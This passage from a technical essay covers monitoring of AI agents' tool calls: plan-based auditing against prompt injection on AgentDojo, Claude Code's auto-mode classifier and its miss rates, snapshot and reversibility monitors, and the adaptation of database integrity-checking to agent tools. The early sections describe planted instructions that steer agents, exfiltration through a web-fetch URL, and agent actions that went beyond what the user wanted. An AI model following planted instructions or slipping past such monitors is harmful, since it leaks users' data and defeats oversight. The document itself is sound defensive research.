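*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured the benefit of exempting reads from a monitor's checks. For each task, a language model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a plan that names the tools the task needs and may restrict their arguments and order. A program then flags every call that deviates from the plan. This protects against prompt injection because the attacker's instructions are not in the plan. But it also causes many false alarms, since the agent often needs a look-up that the plan left out.

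The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, chat, travel and banking while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. Before the experiment, Shavit sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand, based on their descriptions, into 44 local reads (which only look at the user's own data), 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read, `get_webpage`. Shavit then replayed recorded runs of 76 tasks under different exemptions. Without a monitor, 45.7% of attacks succeeded.

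| Calls exempt from the check | Harmless calls flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Local reads | 13.9% | 23.2% | 2.0% |
| Local reads and `get_webpage` | 8.6% | 17.5% | 5.8% |

Exempting local reads removed almost half of the false alarms, and no more attacks succeeded. Shavit counts an attack as successful if the monitor allows its first harmful step, and by definition a local read is never that step, so the unchanged success rate is weak evidence that the exemption is safe. If we instead count from the first call of any kind that served the attack, the success rate rises from 3.3% to 11.4%, because some attacks begin with a look-up such as an email search. The experiment therefore measures how many false alarms a monitor causes by checking reads of the user's own data, on the assumption that those reads are harmless.

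The recorded agent also ran on an old model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. In a small trial with the newer GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs. The attack figures therefore come from an agent that was unusually likely to follow planted instructions. The false alarms come from runs without an attack, so this weakness doesn't affect them.

### A read that sends data out

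`get_webpage` can leak private data even though it only returns a page and changes none of the user's records, so it is not always a harmless read. The agent writes the address that it requests, and the server receives everything in that address, including a customer's phone number if the agent put one there.

The table shows the effect of overlooking this. When Shavit also exempted `get_webpage`, false alarms fell further, but misclassifying that one tool out of 69 almost tripled the share of successful attacks, from 2.0% to 5.8%.

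A web fetch changes the state, so it is not a counterexample to the argument for exempting reads. The state includes messages already sent, and a request to an outside server is a message, even if every record in the shop stays the same. The weather tool from Bolin's example also sends a message, because it gives a location to someone else's server. MCP has a separate mark, "open-world", for tools that deal with outside parties, and a tool can be both read-only and open-world. A monitor that relies only on the read-only mark will exempt such a tool by mistake.

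### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exempts reads from review in everyday use. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that can't modify state, such as file reads and searches, run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web fetches, external tools and changes to files outside the project. A user-defined tool therefore goes to the classifier unless the user has written a rule that allows it.

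Anthropic's current documentation lists some exceptions. The classifier also reviews changes to certain protected files inside the project, such as Claude Code's own settings. Claude Code asks the user for permission the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
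| Ordinary tool calls by employees | 10,000 | wrongly blocked | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | missed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | missed | 5.7% |

The 17% matters most of these figures because it comes from real mistakes by the agent, but it is also the least certain. It amounts to only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

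The classifier could miss fewer dangerous actions if Anthropic accepted more false alarms. It works in two stages, a quick filter and then a more careful check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's documentation, so current error rates may differ.

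The alternative is to ask the user, and Anthropic found that users approve 93% of manual prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably fine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

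The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests frequent prompts wear people down. If so, exempting reads from human review saves time and should also make reviewers better at judging the calls they still check.

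### Changes that someone can undo

Project edits do change the state, so exempting them needs a different justification. Anthropic's reason is that users can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. An edit produces a new state *s′*, but the user can restore *s*.

Version control can restore an overwritten file only if it has a copy of the earlier version. Uncommitted work, which hasn't been saved to the project's history, has no such copy, so overwriting it may be permanent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code looks for uncommitted work before a shell command that would discard it, and shows the classifier what it found. The folder that holds the history is also on the list of protected files, and an edit there could damage the copies that make other edits reversible.

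Someone also has to notice a bad change before anyone relies on it. That is often realistic in a coding project, where a programmer reviews the edits before other people use the code. It is less realistic in the shop. `lower_order_total` is a correctable write, but if a call to it breaks C1, an accountant may use the wrong total before anyone corrects it. Exempting reversible changes is therefore unsound, because it relies on someone to repair the damage.

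A sandbox can make some otherwise irreversible changes reversible. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a monitor called Caper that saves a snapshot of the sandbox and then runs the agent's shell command in it. A language model reads a short report of the effects, such as which files the command deleted, and either accepts the new state or has the monitor restore the snapshot. This post-test can handle commands that no fixed label fits. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project's build instructions can make it delete the source code.

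Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage to a project's files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. On matching tasks with a harmless tool, Caper wrongly blocked 1.0%. But restoring a snapshot cannot bring back data that has left the sandbox, so they switched off the sandbox's network access. Switching off the network would not help with `send_offer`, because its purpose is to reach someone outside.

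Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Their monitor looks for a sequence of steps *π* that would undo a proposed call and gives each step *u* a score *φ*(*u*) between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores up to 1, and a partial remedy, such as a cancellation with a fee, scores less. If the call uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0. The weakest step determines the result:

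*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in *π*

The monitor refuses any state-changing call that scores below 0.8. On τ²-bench, this improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of six models did better on airline tasks, but five of six did worse on retail tasks, where the two strongest models' scores fell by more than 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. This may be because customers often want irreversible actions, such as refunds. The scores measure task completion, not prevented harm, but they suggest that irreversibility is a better reason to check a call than to refuse it.

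A call's effect class determines whether to check it, but not which rules to check it against. `lower_order_total` is a write, so a monitor that uses only effect classes would evaluate all four constraints on it, although only C1 mentions an order's total.

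## The case for checking only the rules a change could break: the database method

When a database satisfies all its constraints, an update such as adding or deleting a row can still break some of them. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for ways to identify which constraints an update could break and to test them while reading as little of the database as possible.

### Why most of the checking repeats old work

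Martinenghi uses the example of a library catalogue that lists each book's title and ISBN, a number that identifies the edition. The constraint is that no ISBN may have two different titles. Suppose the catalogue has a million entries and a librarian adds one more.

The direct method evaluates the whole constraint on the new catalogue by searching for any two entries with the same ISBN and different titles. Even with a good index, the database has to go through all million entries. Almost all of this work is unnecessary, because the old entries satisfied the constraint before the librarian added the new one, and they haven't changed. Any conflict must therefore involve the new entry, so the database only has to look up its ISBN and check whether the catalogue already lists a different title for it.

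This shortcut relies on the consistency assumption, which is that all constraints held before the update. Researchers call the smaller test a simplification of the constraint. "Simpler" has no single definition, but Martinenghi suggests measuring it roughly by the number of stored facts the database has to retrieve or by the number of conditions in the test. The look-up retrieves at most one entry, compared with a million for the full constraint.

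Sometimes there is nothing left to test. If the librarian deletes a book, the remaining entries are all old ones and cannot conflict.

Commercial database systems already do this well for common constraints, such as the uniqueness of a key. For more complex rules, programmers usually write their own checks. Sadri's 1988 thesis, *A Theorem-Proving Approach to Database Integrity*, describes a typical case. A company does not want to send goods to customers who are in debt. The programmer rewrites the delivery rule so that customers who order goods receive them only if they have no debt, instead of stating this as a separate constraint. This works as long as orders are the only way to get goods. If a colleague later adds a rule for free replacements and forgets about debt, nothing will catch the mistake. A separate constraint would apply to both rules, but the database would need an efficient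 way to check it.

### Early methods

Most later work starts from Nicolas's *Logic for improving integrity checking in relational data bases* (1982). *Logic and Databases* (Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas, 1984) describes the method in two steps. The first selects the constraints that the update might make false. The second derives a simplified form *S*(*C*) of each selected constraint *C*. *S*(*C*) must be true in the new state exactly when *C* is, and must take no more work to evaluate. Nicolas obtains *S*(*C*) mainly by replacing the constraint's variables with values from the update. In the catalogue, "any ISBN" becomes the ISBN of the new book.

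Putting in values helps less when a constraint compares one row with many others. In Sadri's example, no secretary may earn more than any manager. If the company hires a secretary, the simplified test still compares the new salary with every manager's. *Fast Maintenance of Integrity Assertions Using Redundant Aggregate Data* (Bernstein, Blaustein and Clarke, 1980) had proposed storing extra values to make such tests fast. If the database stores the lowest salary of any manager, one comparison is enough. The method automatically selects which minima and maxima to store. The database then has to keep these values up to date. For example, when the lowest-paid manager leaves, it has to find the next-lowest salary.

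### When facts follow from other facts

Nicolas's method was for relational databases, which store facts in tables. A deductive database also contains rules for deriving further facts. This makes checking harder, because a small update can have consequences far from the table it changes.

*Integrity Checking in Deductive Databases* (Kowalski, Sadri and Soper, 1987) illustrates this with a database about immigration. One rule gives the right of residence to registered foreigners with no criminal record. A constraint says that nobody with the right of residence may have been deported. Frank is a registered foreigner with a criminal record, and the authorities have deported him. The database is consistent, because Frank has no right of residence.

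Now someone deletes Frank's criminal record. Under the rule, this deletion produces a new fact, Frank's right of residence, which conflicts with his deportation. The constraint doesn't mention criminal records, so a method that looked only for constraints naming the changed table would have missed the violation.

An insertion can also remove a derived fact. Suppose Alan is a registered foreigner with a job and no criminal record, and a second constraint forbids anyone to be employed without the right of residence. If someone adds a criminal record for Alan, the database can no longer derive his right of residence, so it violates this constraint.

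*Integrity Constraint Checking in Stratified Databases* (Lloyd, Sonenberg and Topor, 1987) extended simplification to databases of this kind, provided that no derived fact depends on its own absence. According to Kowalski and colleagues, methods in this family first derive a smaller set of constraints from the update and then evaluate that set on the database.

Sadri and Kowalski (1988) combined the two stages into a single proof search that starts from the update. In Frank's case, the search starts from the fact that he no longer has a criminal record. It uses the rule to derive his right of residence, applies the constraint, and finds the deportation, which completes the proof of a violation. Alan's case needs an extra inference rule for facts that disappear. To apply it, the program must show that his right of residence followed from the old database and no longer follows from the new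 one.

Any violation this search finds is real. For keeping errors out, it is more important to guarantee that there is no violation when the search finds none. But Sadri and Kowalski proved this only for databases whose rules contain no "not" and for updates that delete nothing, which excludes both Frank and Alan. Nüssel and colleagues later adapted the procedure in *A complete proof procedure for efficient integrity checking in deductive databases* and proved that their version always terminates with the right answer for large classes of databases.

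### Deriving triggers from constraints

A database can also store the checks as triggers, which are programs that it runs automatically after certain operations. Programmers often write triggers by hand and can easily forget an operation that should run one. Ceri and Widom, in *Deriving Production Rules for Constraint Maintenance* (1990), showed how to derive the list of these operations from the constraint.

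The example is a database for designing electricity networks, in which wires run through tubes from power plants to users. Each constraint describes states that must not occur, such as a wire whose voltage exceeds the maximum for its type. A program reads the constraint's text and lists every operation that could produce such a state.

For changes to existing rows, the program lists almost every column that the constraint mentions. In the voltage example, these are the wire's voltage and type, and the name and maximum voltage of each wire type. Usually, either insertions or deletions are dangerous, but not both. The program starts by assuming that insertions can cause a violation, and switches between insertions and deletions at each "not". For example, if a constraint forbids tubes that do *not* contain a wire, deleting a wire is dangerous and inserting one isn't. Totals and averages can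 go up or down when rows are added or removed, so by default the program lists both operations.

| Constraint | Insertions and deletions that could break it |
|---|---|
| No wire exceeds the maximum voltage for its type | inserting a wire, inserting a wire type |
| Every tube contains at least one wire | inserting a tube, deleting a wire |
| A plant's outgoing power does not exceed what it produces | inserting a plant, inserting a wire |

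In the last row, the program leaves out deleting a wire because the power in a wire is always positive, so deleting one can only lower the total.

The list can be longer than necessary. If every wire already has a listed type and no type appears twice, inserting a new wire type cannot affect any existing wire. The program lists this insertion anyway because it analyses only the form of the constraint, not what else is true of the data. Such an error adds some checking time but lets no violation through.

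The program uses the list to produce a template for a trigger. The template specifies which operations activate the trigger and contains a query that looks for violations. A person then writes the response, which may undo the transaction or repair the data. For instance, if a wire has no tube, the trigger can add one, so the network designer never has to place tubes by hand.

Repairs can cause new violations, which activate further triggers, and the process might never end. Ceri and Widom therefore draw a graph of which triggers can activate which others and ask the user to inspect every loop. In their own example, two loops could have run forever, and they hadn't noticed either before the analysis. They prove that if each repair restores its own constraint and no loop runs forever, every transaction ends in a state that satisfies all constraints.

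The triggers also benefit from the consistency assumption. When a designer adds a wire, the voltage query needs to examine only new or changed wires. Ceri and Widom's method can narrow the query this way automatically if all the dangerous operations affect a single table and the query refers to that table only once. Half of the triggers in their example met these conditions.

### Denials and weakest preconditions

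Ceri and Widom's analysis determines when to run a query, but the query stays close to the original constraint. Martinenghi's procedure computes a new, smaller query for each kind of update.

The procedure requires constraints in denial form, which states what must never occur. If *b*(*X*, *Y*) means that the catalogue lists a book with ISBN *X* and title *Y*, the constraint on titles is:

← *b*(*X*, *Y*) ∧ *b*(*X*, *Z*) ∧ *Y* ≠ *Z*

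One can read the arrow as "it is an error if". The denial applies to all values of *X*, *Y* and *Z*, so it is an error if any ISBN *X* has two different titles, *Y* and *Z*.

The aim is a pre-test, which predicts from the old state *s* whether the new state *s′* will satisfy the constraints *C*. (Nicolas's method produces a post-test.) A test *W* is a weakest precondition if, for every state *s*:

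*W*(*s*) ⇔ *C*(*s′*)

The term comes from Edsger Dijkstra's work on proving programs correct. "Weakest" means that the test requires no more than necessary. Requiring an empty catalogue would also guarantee that adding a book is safe, but it would reject nearly every harmless addition.

A weakest precondition has to give the right answer for every state, including those that already violate a constraint. Under the consistency assumption, a conditional weakest precondition is enough, and it has to satisfy the same formula only for states in which *C*(*s*) is true. Every weakest precondition is therefore also a conditional one, but a conditional one can take much less computation to evaluate.

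If ISBN 5 already had two titles in the catalogue, adding a book with ISBN 17 would leave the catalogue in violation. A weakest precondition has to detect this, so checking it means searching all entries. Checking a conditional weakest precondition only requires looking up ISBN 17, because we assume the other entries contain no such error. *Don't go gaga with GIGO* (Decker and Martinenghi, 2024) studies what such tests still guarantee when that assumption is false.

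### The After step

Martinenghi's procedure has two steps, After and Optimize. The After step rewrites the constraint so that evaluating it on the old catalogue shows whether the original constraint will hold for the new one.

Suppose the librarian adds a book with ISBN **i** and title **t**. The bold letters are placeholders for values that the librarian will supply later. The new catalogue will list a book (*X*, *Y*) if the old one lists it or if it is the book just added:

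*b*(*X*, *Y*) ∨ (*X* = **i** ∧ *Y* = **t**)

After puts this expression in place of *b* wherever *b* occurs in the constraint. It occurs twice, so the result is:

← (*b*(*X*, *Y*) ∨ (*X* = **i** ∧ *Y* = **t**)) ∧ (*b*(*X*, *Z*) ∨ (*X* = **i** ∧ *Z* = **t**)) ∧ *Y* ≠ *Z*

Each of the two conflicting entries can be either old or new, which gives four combinations. After writes each of them as a separate denial:

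1. Both entries are old: ← *b*(*X*, *Y*) ∧ *b*(*X*, *Z*) ∧ *Y* ≠ *Z*
2. The first is old and the second new: ← *b*(*X*, *Y*) ∧ *X* = **i** ∧ *Z* = **t** ∧ *Y* ≠ *Z*
3. The first is new and the second old: ← *X* = **i** ∧ *Y* = **t** ∧ *b*(*X*, *Z*) ∧ *Y* ≠ *Z*
4. Both are new: ← *X* = **i** ∧ *Y* = **t** ∧ *X* = **i** ∧ *Z* = **t** ∧ *Y* ≠ *Z*

Together, these four denials are a weakest precondition. They are correct, but checking them saves no work, because the first is the original constraint and still requires a search of the whole catalogue.

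### The Optimize step

Optimize removes redundancies. It first simplifies each denial separately. Where a denial contains *X* = **i**, Optimize replaces *X* with **i** and drops the equation. The second denial becomes ← *b*(**i**, *Y*) ∧ *Y* ≠ **t**, and the third becomes ← *b*(**i**, *Z*) ∧ **t** ≠ *Z*.

In the fourth denial, both titles become **t**, which leaves the condition **t** ≠ **t**. This can never be true, meaning that a single new book cannot conflict with itself, so Optimize deletes the denial.

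Optimize then checks whether any of the remaining denials subsumes another. One denial subsumes another if, after a suitable replacement of its variables, all its conditions also appear in the other. The first denial then covers every error the second describes, so the second doesn't need to be tested. For example, the denial "nobody may borrow a reference book" subsumes "no student may borrow a reference book".

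The second and third denials in the catalogue example differ only in the name of a variable and the order of the two titles. Each subsumes the other, so Optimize deletes the third. The duplicate arose because the constraint refers to two entries without fixing their order.

The first denial is identical to the original constraint. By the consistency assumption, that constraint holds in the old catalogue, so the test cannot fail and Optimize deletes it too. This is the only deletion that needs the assumption, and it is also the one that saves nearly all the work. One denial is left:

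← *b*(**i**, *Y*) ∧ *Y* ≠ **t**

Adding a book is an error if the catalogue already lists its ISBN with a different title. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, a programmer could check for this with `SELECT 1 FROM b WHERE isbn = :i AND title <> :t`. If the query returns a row, the database refuses the new book. Suppose the librarian wants to add *Emma* under ISBN 17. If the catalogue has no book with that number, or already lists *Emma* under it, the query returns nothing and the librarian can go ahead. If it lists *Persuasion* under that number, the query returns a row and the database refuses *Emma*.

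For harder cases, Optimize also uses resolution, a standard rule of logic that derives a new statement from two others. Besides the constraints, it can rely on facts that someone has declared trustworthy. In one of Martinenghi's examples, a constraint requires certain rows to exist, and an update deletes a whole group of rows. A trusted fact implies that none of the deleted rows could be ones the constraint needs, so Optimize removes every denial and the update needs no test.

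### One test for each kind of update

The derivation did not depend on which book the librarian was adding, so the database's designer can run the procedure once for the update "add a book" and store the resulting query. When the librarian adds *Emma*, the database fills in the two placeholders and runs the query. Deriving the query may take some time, but the designer does this before anyone uses the database.

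A placeholder differs from a known value in one respect, which matters when an update adds several facts at once. Martinenghi gives the example of a conference at which nobody may review their own paper or a paper by someone they have published with. An update adds a submission **c** by author **a** and assigns reviewer **b** to it. If **a** and **b** are two known, different people, the simplified test has five parts:

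- **b** is not already listed as an author of **c**.
- **a** is not already a reviewer of **c**.
- **a** and **b** have never published together.
- **b** has never published with any other listed author of **c**.
- **a** has never published with any other reviewer of **c**.

If **a** and **b** are placeholders, they might stand for the same person, who would then review their own paper. Neither of the first two look-ups would find this error, because both facts are new and therefore missing from the old database. The stored test therefore needs a sixth part, **a** ≠ **b**.

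This example also shows that a simplification can be longer than the original. The two constraints contain six conditions in total, and the first five parts of the test contain ten. The test still takes much less work to run, because each part starts from a particular paper or person, while checking the original constraints would mean going through every review of every submission.

### Proving that a transaction never needs a test

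A designer can sometimes prove in advance that an operation will never break a constraint, so the database doesn't have to test that constraint for it. The operation is usually a transaction, a fixed program that makes several changes as a single unit. Casanova and Bernstein had designed a logic for such proofs by 1979, but Gallaire and colleagues call the logic elegant but theoretical. According to Spelt and Balsters, in *Automatic Verification of Transactions on an Object-Oriented Database*, Sheard and Stemple introduced the practical approach in 1989, in which a theorem prover looks for the proof automatically.

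Spelt and Balsters applied this approach to databases that store objects instead of plain tables. Let *T* be a transaction, *p* the values that a user supplies, and *Pre* any conditions that must be true before the transaction may run. The theorem prover has to show, for every state *s* and all values *p*:

*C*(*s*) ∧ *Pre*(*s*, *p*) ⇒ *C*(*T*(*s*, *p*))

In words, if the constraint and the preconditions are true before the transaction, the constraint is true after it. The premise *C*(*s*) is the consistency assumption.

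Sheard and Stemple's example, which Spelt and Balsters reuse, is a job agency. Under one constraint, nobody may be an applicant for a job they already hold. The transaction Hire gives a person a job by removing it from their applications and adding it to their placements. The proof that Hire preserves the constraint has two cases. The new job can't cause a violation, since Hire has just removed it from the applications. Any other job the person holds was not among their applications before, because the proof assumes that the constraint held then, and Hire adds no applications. The agency therefore never needs to test this constraint when it runs Hire.

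Another constraint requires the agency to mark a job as filled if and only if someone holds it. Hire marks the job as filled and records the placement of the person whose identity number the user entered. If nobody had that number, Hire would mark the job as filled without placing anyone, which would violate the constraint. Hire is safe only because its precondition requires that the person exist.

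Preconditions also add work, because they have to be tested each time the transaction runs. The transaction Subscribe, which registers a new person, requires that nobody in the database already has the same identity number. Without this precondition, the prover reports a possible conflict with the constraint that identity numbers are unique. With it, the proof succeeds, but the database still has to look up the number, which is the same look-up that simplification would have produced.

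A failed proof does not mean that the transaction is unsafe, because there may be a proof that the program didn't find. Whether or not one exists, the database keeps the ordinary test for that constraint, so proofs and simplification work well together. Spelt and Balsters use a theorem prover called Isabelle. Its simplest tools handle the easy cases, such as a transaction that changes only people's ages and a constraint that doesn't mention age. A more powerful search handles the rest, and it may take hundreds of small steps even when the proof looks simple.

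Lawley (2000), in *Program Transformation for Proving Database Transaction Safety*, connects the two methods by treating the transaction as a program and computing its weakest precondition. This can show that the transaction is safe or provide a simple condition to test before running it.

### Recursion, negation and totals

Martinenghi's procedure covers a wide range of constraints, including most of those commonly used in databases. It doesn't cover recursive rules, which refer to themselves, such as the rule that a person's ancestors are their parents and their parents' ancestors. The After step has to replace every derived fact with its definition until only stored facts remain. The definition of "ancestor" contains "ancestor", so the replacement would never end.

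Negation causes a different problem. Consider a constraint that every person listed as a parent must have a child. As a denial, it says that it is an error if *X* is a parent and there is no *Y* who is a child of *X*:

← parent(*X*) ∧ ¬∃*Y* child_of(*X*, *Y*)

If a program drops the "there is" (the symbol ∃), the meaning of the denial changes. It would then be an error if *X* is a parent and even one *Y* is not a child of *X*, so everybody would have to be a child of every parent. Carelessly replacing definitions can cause this mistake. Earlier versions of the procedure avoided the problem by excluding such constraints, but Martinenghi's extended version keeps the "there is" and can simplify the expression inside it, even when such expressions are nested.

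In one of Martinenghi's test cases, a database treats a man and a woman as married if they have a child together. Its constraints are that nobody may be listed as both a man and a woman, and that no parent may be unmarried. When someone adds the fact that **a** is a man, the procedure reduces these constraints to checking whether the database already lists **a** as a woman and, if **a** has any children, whether a woman is also a parent of one of them. It doesn't check families that don't include **a**.

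Totals and other aggregates are harder to simplify because the changed item alone does not show whether the rule still holds. Suppose the library allows at most 200 kilograms of books on each shelf. When a librarian adds a book, the database can ignore all the other shelves, but it still has to add up the weights on that shelf or keep a running total, much as Bernstein and colleagues keep minima and maxima. Martinenghi has worked out separate simplification rules for aggregates and for arithmetic. One can use them together with the rules for negation, but whether a combined method could find smaller tests is an open question.

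Transition rules also need some preparation, since the procedure examines one state at a time. Sadri's example is that salaries must never decrease. If the database keeps every salary with its date, the rule becomes an ordinary denial:

← salary(*X*, *Y*, *T*) ∧ salary(*X*, *Z*, *T′*) ∧ *T* < *T′* ∧ *Z* < *Y*

It is an error if a person's salary is ever lower than it was at an earlier time. When the company records a new salary, the simplified test needs to look only at that person's history.

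### Whether a smallest test always exists

Optimize always terminates, but it doesn't always find the smallest test. This is because it must prove that a denial is redundant before deleting it, and no program can decide redundancy in every case.

The difficulty comes from query containment, the problem of deciding whether every answer to one query is also an answer to another, whatever the database contains. A denial is effectively a query that must return nothing. It is redundant if any database that violates it would also violate another part of the test or a constraint that already holds. Martinenghi notes that a procedure can produce perfect simplifications only if query containment is decidable, meaning that some program always gives the right answer in finite time. For databases with recursive rules, containment is undecidable even without negation.

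Optimize is therefore approximate. It uses a fixed set of rewriting rules and limits the length of the formulas that resolution may produce, so it always stops. Martinenghi has shown that it finds every redundancy for some restricted kinds of constraint, but nobody has determined exactly what it misses for the more expressive kinds.

Optimize deletes a condition only after proving that the deletion is harmless. If it fails to recognize a redundant condition, the database does some unnecessary work but still catches every violation, as long as the consistency assumption is true.

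## The database method applied to an agent's tools

A tool resembles a kind of update for which a database designer derives a test in advance. Each call to `issue_refund` adds one refund to the shop's records, and only the order and the amount vary. If the monitor's designer writes the tool as an update with placeholders for those two values, Martinenghi's procedure can derive a small test from the shop's constraints.

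| In a database | In an agent |
|---|---|
| a kind of update, such as "add a book" | a tool, such as `issue_refund` |
| the update's placeholders | the tool's arguments, plus values that the shop's software fills in, such as the date |
| an integrity constraint | a safety rule about the shop's records |
| deriving the simplified test | happens when someone connects the tool |
| evaluating the test | happens before each call |

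If the shop adds a constraint, the designer derives its tests for all the existing tools, so nobody has to work out from memory which tools the new rule affects. If someone changes what a tool does, the designer derives that tool's tests again.

### The constraints as denials

Let order(*O*, *C*, *T*) mean that customer *C* placed order *O* with total *T*, and refund(*R*, *O*, *X*) that refund *R* pays back *X* on order *O*. Similarly, offer(*M*, *C*, *D*) means that the shop sent offer *M* to *C* at time *D*, and optout(*C*, *E*) that *C* opted out of advertising at time *E*. The shop's four constraints are then:

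- C1: ← refund(*R*, *O*, *X*) ∧ order(*O*, *C*, *T*) ∧ *X* > *T*
- C2: ← refund(*R*, *O*, *X*) ∧ refund(*S*, *O*, *Y*) ∧ *R* ≠ *S*
- C3: ← refund(*R*, *O*, *X*) ∧ ¬∃*C*,*T* order(*O*, *C*, *T*)
- C4: ← offer(*M*, *C*, *D*) ∧ optout(*C*, *E*) ∧ *D* > *E*

The times in C4 have to include the time of day. With dates alone, an offer sent in the afternoon to someone who opted out that morning would satisfy the constraint.

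Equality is the only comparison built into Martinenghi's procedure, so the "greater than" in C1 and C4 goes slightly beyond it. This doesn't affect the derivations here, because they never use the meaning of ">". But without rules for ">", the procedure can produce unnecessary tests. For example, for a tool that only ever raised order totals, it would derive a test for C1 that could never fail.

### Deriving the tests

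`issue_refund` adds a refund of **x** on order **o**. The shop's software gives the refund a new number **r**. After the call, the refunds are:

refund(*R*, *O*, *X*) ∨ (*R* = **r** ∧ *O* = **o** ∧ *X* = **x**)

C1 mentions refunds once, so the After step splits it into one denial for old refunds and one for the new refund. The denial for old refunds is C1 itself, which held before the call, so Optimize deletes it. This leaves:

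← order(**o**, *C*, *T*) ∧ **x** > *T*

It is an error if the refund exceeds the order's total. C2 mentions refunds twice, so it produces four denials, as in the library catalogue example. Optimize reduces them to ← refund(*S*, **o**, *Y*) ∧ *S* ≠ **r**. The software never reuses a refund number, so the designer can declare this as a trusted fact, and Optimize then drops the last condition. This leaves ← refund(*S*, **o**, *Y*), which makes it an error if the order already has a refund. C3 becomes ← ¬∃*C*,*T* order(**o**, *C*, *T*), which makes it an error if the order doesn't exist. C4 doesn't mention refunds, so After leaves it unchanged and Optimize deletes it.

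`lower_order_total` replaces the total of order **o** with **t**. For all other orders, C1 still holds. For order **o**, After produces:

← refund(*R*, **o**, *X*) ∧ order(**o**, *C*, *T*) ∧ *X* > **t**

Optimize can drop the condition in the middle, because C3 guarantees that an order with a refund exists. The monitor then only has to check whether any refund on **o** exceeds the new total. C3 also involves orders, but changing a total doesn't remove an order, so C3 needs no test.

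`delete_order` removes order **o**. This doesn't affect C3 for refunds on other orders, but a refund on **o** would now refer to a missing order. The test for C3 is therefore ← refund(*R*, **o**, *X*), which gives an error if **o** has any refund. Deleting an order can't make C1 false, because C1 forbids a combination of a refund and an order, and a deletion creates no new combinations.

`send_offer` adds an offer to customer **c** at the current time **d**. C4 becomes ← optout(**c**, *E*) ∧ **d** > *E*, which makes the call an error if the customer has already opted out. `get_order` changes nothing, so After returns all four constraints unchanged and Optimize deletes them all.

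| Tool | What the monitor tests before the call | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | nothing | none |
| `issue_refund` | the order exists, its total is at least **x**, and it has no refund yet | C3, C1, C2 |
| `lower_order_total` | no refund on the order exceeds **t** | C1 |
| `delete_order` | the order has no refund | C3 |
| `send_offer` | the customer has not opted out | C4 |

The five tools and four constraints form 20 pairs, of which only six need a test. A monitor that used effect classes would skip `get_order` but still evaluate every constraint in full for the other four tools, which makes 16 pairs.

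The difference in work per test can be much larger. Suppose the shop has a million refunds on record. To test C2 in full, the database has to group them all by order number and look for a group with more than one refund, and it has to do so every time the agent proposes a refund. The derived test is one query:

`SELECT 1 FROM refunds WHERE order_id = :o`

With an index on the order number, the database can find an order's refunds without reading the whole table. If each page of the index holds 200 entries, three levels of pages cover eight million refunds. The query therefore reads three index pages and, because C2 held before the call, at most one refund. It would take about as long if the shop had two million refunds.

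### What a description of `sync_records` would save

The designer has no update pattern for `sync_records`, so After has nothing to substitute for the old tables, and all four constraints need a full test. This must be a post-test, with the script run inside a database transaction. That works for C1, C2 and C3 but not for C4, because the script may already have sent an offer. Unless the monitor can stop the script from sending anything, it should refuse the call or ask a person.

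Suppose the employee declares a footprint like those in Kovalenko and Redchych, and the script writes only to `order:*`. C2 and C4 don't mention orders, so they need no test. The monitor still has to test C1 and C3 on every order that has a refund, because the script may have changed any order. It still has to run these tests after the call, because a footprint shows where a call may write but not what it writes. But undoing the transaction is now enough, because the script sends no messages.

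An exact update pattern allows a test before the call. Suppose the script takes new order totals from a table of corrections that the shop already holds, and changes nothing else. Martinenghi's updates can be defined by a query, so the pattern can refer to this table. If correction(*O*, *T*) means that order *O* should have total *T*, the test is:

← correction(*O*, *T*) ∧ refund(*R*, *O*, *X*) ∧ *X* > *T*

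With twelve corrections in the table, the monitor makes twelve look-ups.

| Description of the script | Constraints to test | Records to examine | Time of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | C1 to C4 | all | after the call |
| writes to any order | C1, C3 | every order with a refund | after the call |
| writes to the order named in the call | C1, C3 | one order and its refund | after the call |
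| exact update pattern | C1 | the refunds on the corrected orders | before the call |

The time needed to check a tool thus depends on how precisely someone has described it. An overly broad description only wastes time, but the monitor can miss violations if the description is too narrow. For example, if the script also issued refunds, a monitor relying on the footprint `order:*` would never test C2.

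### Several calls as one update

A monitor that tests calls one at a time can reject a harmless pair of calls. Suppose the shop also requires each order's total to equal the sum of its item prices. An order has two items, priced at 30 and 20, and a total of 50, but the second price should have been 10. To fix the order, the agent needs one call to change the price to 10 and another to change the total to 40. Either call alone breaks the rule, so the monitor would refuse both, even though together they leave a correct order.

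Conversely, if the monitor tests several calls on the same starting state, each call can pass even though running them all violates a constraint. Suppose order 17 has a total of 50 and no refund, and the agent proposes to refund 40 and lower the total to 30. The refund passes because 40 is less than 50. The lower total passes because there is no refund to compare it with. If both calls run, the order has a total of 30 and a refund of 40, which violates C1.

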